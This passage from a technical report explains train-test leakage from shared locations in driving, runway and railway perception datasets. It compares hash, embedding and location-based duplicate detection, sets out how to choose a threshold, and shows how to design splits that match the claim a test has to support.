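Errors in the map can affect the driving too. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares the two kinds of split for SparseDrive, a system that also plans the car's path. When the training and test sets came from separate places, its map score fell by 59% and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%.

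*AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) instead keeps the original split and divides its validation results by whether the place appeared in training. For a 100 by 50 metre area around the car, mAP was 90.1 in familiar places and 39.3 in unfamiliar ones. The gap was modest for a 60 by 30 metre area. The model also receives aerial photographs, which are the same on every visit, so it has an unusually good chance to memorise a place. Dividing the results this way requires no retraining, but the familiar and unfamiliar places may differ in difficulty.

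### How far the result carries over to detection

Map prediction is an extreme case because the correct map of a road is almost the same on every visit. *Polymap* (2025) asserts that this geographic overlap doesn't affect object detection, because different objects may appear on the same road at different times. Lilja and colleagues also consider the original splits fair for detection, since splitting by time stops the same vehicle from appearing in the same position in both sets.

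That argument is stronger for pedestrians than for runways or railway signals, which don't move. A runway detector could rely on familiar scenery, as noted for LARD. Its score would probably not drop by the same amount, though, because a map model's score includes things outside its view, whereas a detector only has to find a runway that is in view. Even for map prediction, MapTRv2 lost 46.5 points on one dataset and 10.1 on the other, so developers can't correct for places shared between the sets by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

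Overlap may also have no visible effect. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a dataset of laser scans from an Indian city, has 306 test scenes that overlap with the training area and 180 that don't. The models label each point in a scan, using either 12 or 21 classes. On the scenes without overlap, they scored 0.33 percentage points higher with 12 classes and 0.08 points lower with 21. However, 162 of the 180 scenes without overlap came from one of the two test routes, compared with 120 of the 306 with overlap. If that route was easier, it could have hidden a benefit from overlap, so it remains unclear whether overlap changed the scores.

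### Finding near-copies

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* and found that the engineers commonly detected leakage through general judgement and odd results rather than with specific tools. There are four main ways to search for leakage directly.

**File hashes** find exact copies quickly and almost never raise false alarms, but they miss a photograph that someone has resized or saved again. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) shows one photograph stored as two files with the same dimensions but different hashes. Hashes of the decoded pixels didn't match either, because saving the picture again had changed the pixels. Exact copies can still make up most of the duplicates. In a collection of plant images, *CropCop* (2026) found 3,233 duplicate relationships that crossed the existing split's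 boundaries, and 2,876 of them were exact.

Perceptual hashes can match copies of an image despite small changes in size, compression or colour. They miss different views of the same runway and can wrongly match two different places with a similar layout of light and dark.

**Embeddings** are lists of numbers that a neural network calculates from images, and similar images should have similar lists. They can match images of the same scene despite changes in viewpoint, but may also match two different runways because both images contain a runway. *CleanPatrick* (2025) shows that they also miss duplicates. The researchers had used embeddings to find possible duplicates among 16,574 images. Experts later reviewed 450 pairs that three other methods had ranked highly but the embeddings had not retrieved, and confirmed 17 new duplicates. The 450 pairs were a sample of 15,000, so there could have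 been over 500 more duplicates, or fewer if the three methods' lists overlapped.

Comparing **location and time records** can link images that look nothing alike, such as the same street in summer and on a winter night. This fails if the records are missing or wrong, and it wrongly links images from two cameras that stand in the same place but face opposite ways. The maximum distance for linking two images also has to suit the object. In the invented dataset, two images of one runway could be taken several kilometres apart, so a 5-metre limit would miss most of the links, and it would be better to compare which runway each image shows.

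Developers can use the methods in sequence. *ViCo* (2026), which concerns chart images, first removes training images with the same file hash as a test image, then those whose perceptual hash differs from a test image's in at most 4 of 64 bits, and then those with an embedding similarity of at least 0.88 to a test image, where 1 is a perfect match. These thresholds may not suit photographs of runways.

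### Choosing a threshold

The perceptual hashes from the D-LeDe study illustrate the choice. Its researchers compared every training image with every test image, about 11.8 million pairs in KITTI and 8.0 million in Cirrus. The Cirrus test sequences come from different places than the training sequences, so the matches in Cirrus are probably chance resemblances. Multiplying their number by the ratio of KITTI pairs to Cirrus pairs gives a rough estimate of the false alarms in KITTI.

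| Most bits that may differ | Matches in Cirrus | Matches in KITTI | Estimated false alarms in KITTI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 4,513 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 9,654 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 15,701 | 7 |
| 10 | 47 | 27,369 | 69 |

Raising the limit from 2 bits to 10 finds nearly 23,000 more matches for about 69 false alarms, so 10 is the better choice for this search. A 10-bit limit is also conventional, although Babu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture every degree of similarity.

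The invented dataset would have 15.1 million pairs of training and test images. At the rate in Cirrus, a limit of 10 bits would produce about 88 false alarms, few enough for an engineer to inspect. But runway images may resemble one another more than street scenes do, because most show a pale strip below a horizon. The developers should therefore measure the false alarms on pairs from different airports. They can estimate how many related images the hash misses by trying it on consecutive images from the same approach. If only 80% of those pairs are within 10 bits, the hash misses a fifth of even the most closely related pairs.

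The similarity threshold has to be stricter if a program groups matching images automatically. *A Simple Detector with Frame Dynamics is a Strong Tracker* (2025) links every pair of images that passes a threshold and treats each connected chain as one group. This keeps similar images together, which the method in *E-Waste-Bench* might not do, but a single false match can join two unrelated groups. At the Cirrus rate, a search of all 12,000 invented images would produce about 410 false links between runways. If these were spread at random, they would probably join all 60 runways into one group, making a split impossible. The engineers should therefore check the links before forming groups. In the plant collection, a second check of 2,031 doubtful links rejected 99 of them.

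The threshold also determines how widespread the problem appears. Babu, Staron and colleagues (2026) audited six driving datasets in *Evaluating Train-Test Data Leakage in Automotive Image Datasets*. They found 4,513 almost identical pairs in KITTI, affecting 25% of its test images, and 562 in ZOD, affecting 5%. BDD100k, ONCE, Cirrus and SODA10M had at most three pairs each. The KITTI count matches the table's count for 2 bits, so the audit probably used that limit and the same 70/30 split, which the researchers had made themselves. With a looser limit, it would have found more pairs. The low counts for the other four datasets are good evidence against near-identical frames, but their subsets could still show the same streets on different days.

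### Matching the group to the claim

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* advises separating subsets by place, time and image features. However, separating them by place can make the test harder than actual operation. A train on a fixed line passes the same signals every day, so a test that used only unfamiliar signals would underestimate how well the system recognizes the ones on its route.

The group should therefore follow the claim that the test has to support.

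| Claim | What must be new in the test | What training may share with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system finds any runway in Europe | Airports | Types of weather and light |
| It finds the runways on an approved list | Approaches, on later dates | The listed runways |
| It reads the signals on one railway line | Journeys, on later dates | The signals on that line |
| It finds pedestrians in any city | People and cities | Types of street |

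Later test dates matter for the second and third claims because the system will be used at familiar sites after training has ended. By then, someone may have repainted the markings or put up a building nearby. If the developers chose the test dates at random, the training set could include images from the days just before and after each test date.

Some systems will be used both at sites in their training data and at new ones. Suppose the invented detector misses 1% of runways that were in its training data and 5% of others, and that 90% of landings will be at runways in the training data. Its miss rate in service would be 1.4%, which a test on only one of the two groups would not give. The developers can test both groups and weight the results by their share of landings. They should also report the two rates separately, because an airline that adds destinations will have a higher miss rate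 than the weighted average.

With enough places, careful division can largely overcome the other objection, that separating places upsets the required proportions. Lilja and colleagues drew their boundaries by hand and kept a 70/15/15 split of nuScenes in which each subset had a similar mix of weather and times of day. *Improving Object Detection for Time-Lapse Imagery Using Temporal Features in Wildlife Monitoring* (2024) split its images by camera and rejected any division that put more than 25% of them in the validation or test set. It assigned one camera, which had only 14 images, to the training set to reduce a single camera's influence on the validation and test sets. The mix of species, object sizes and day and night images was fairly consistent across the three subsets.

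With only four rainy-night runways, the invented developers may have to fly to more airports or limit their claim to listed runways.
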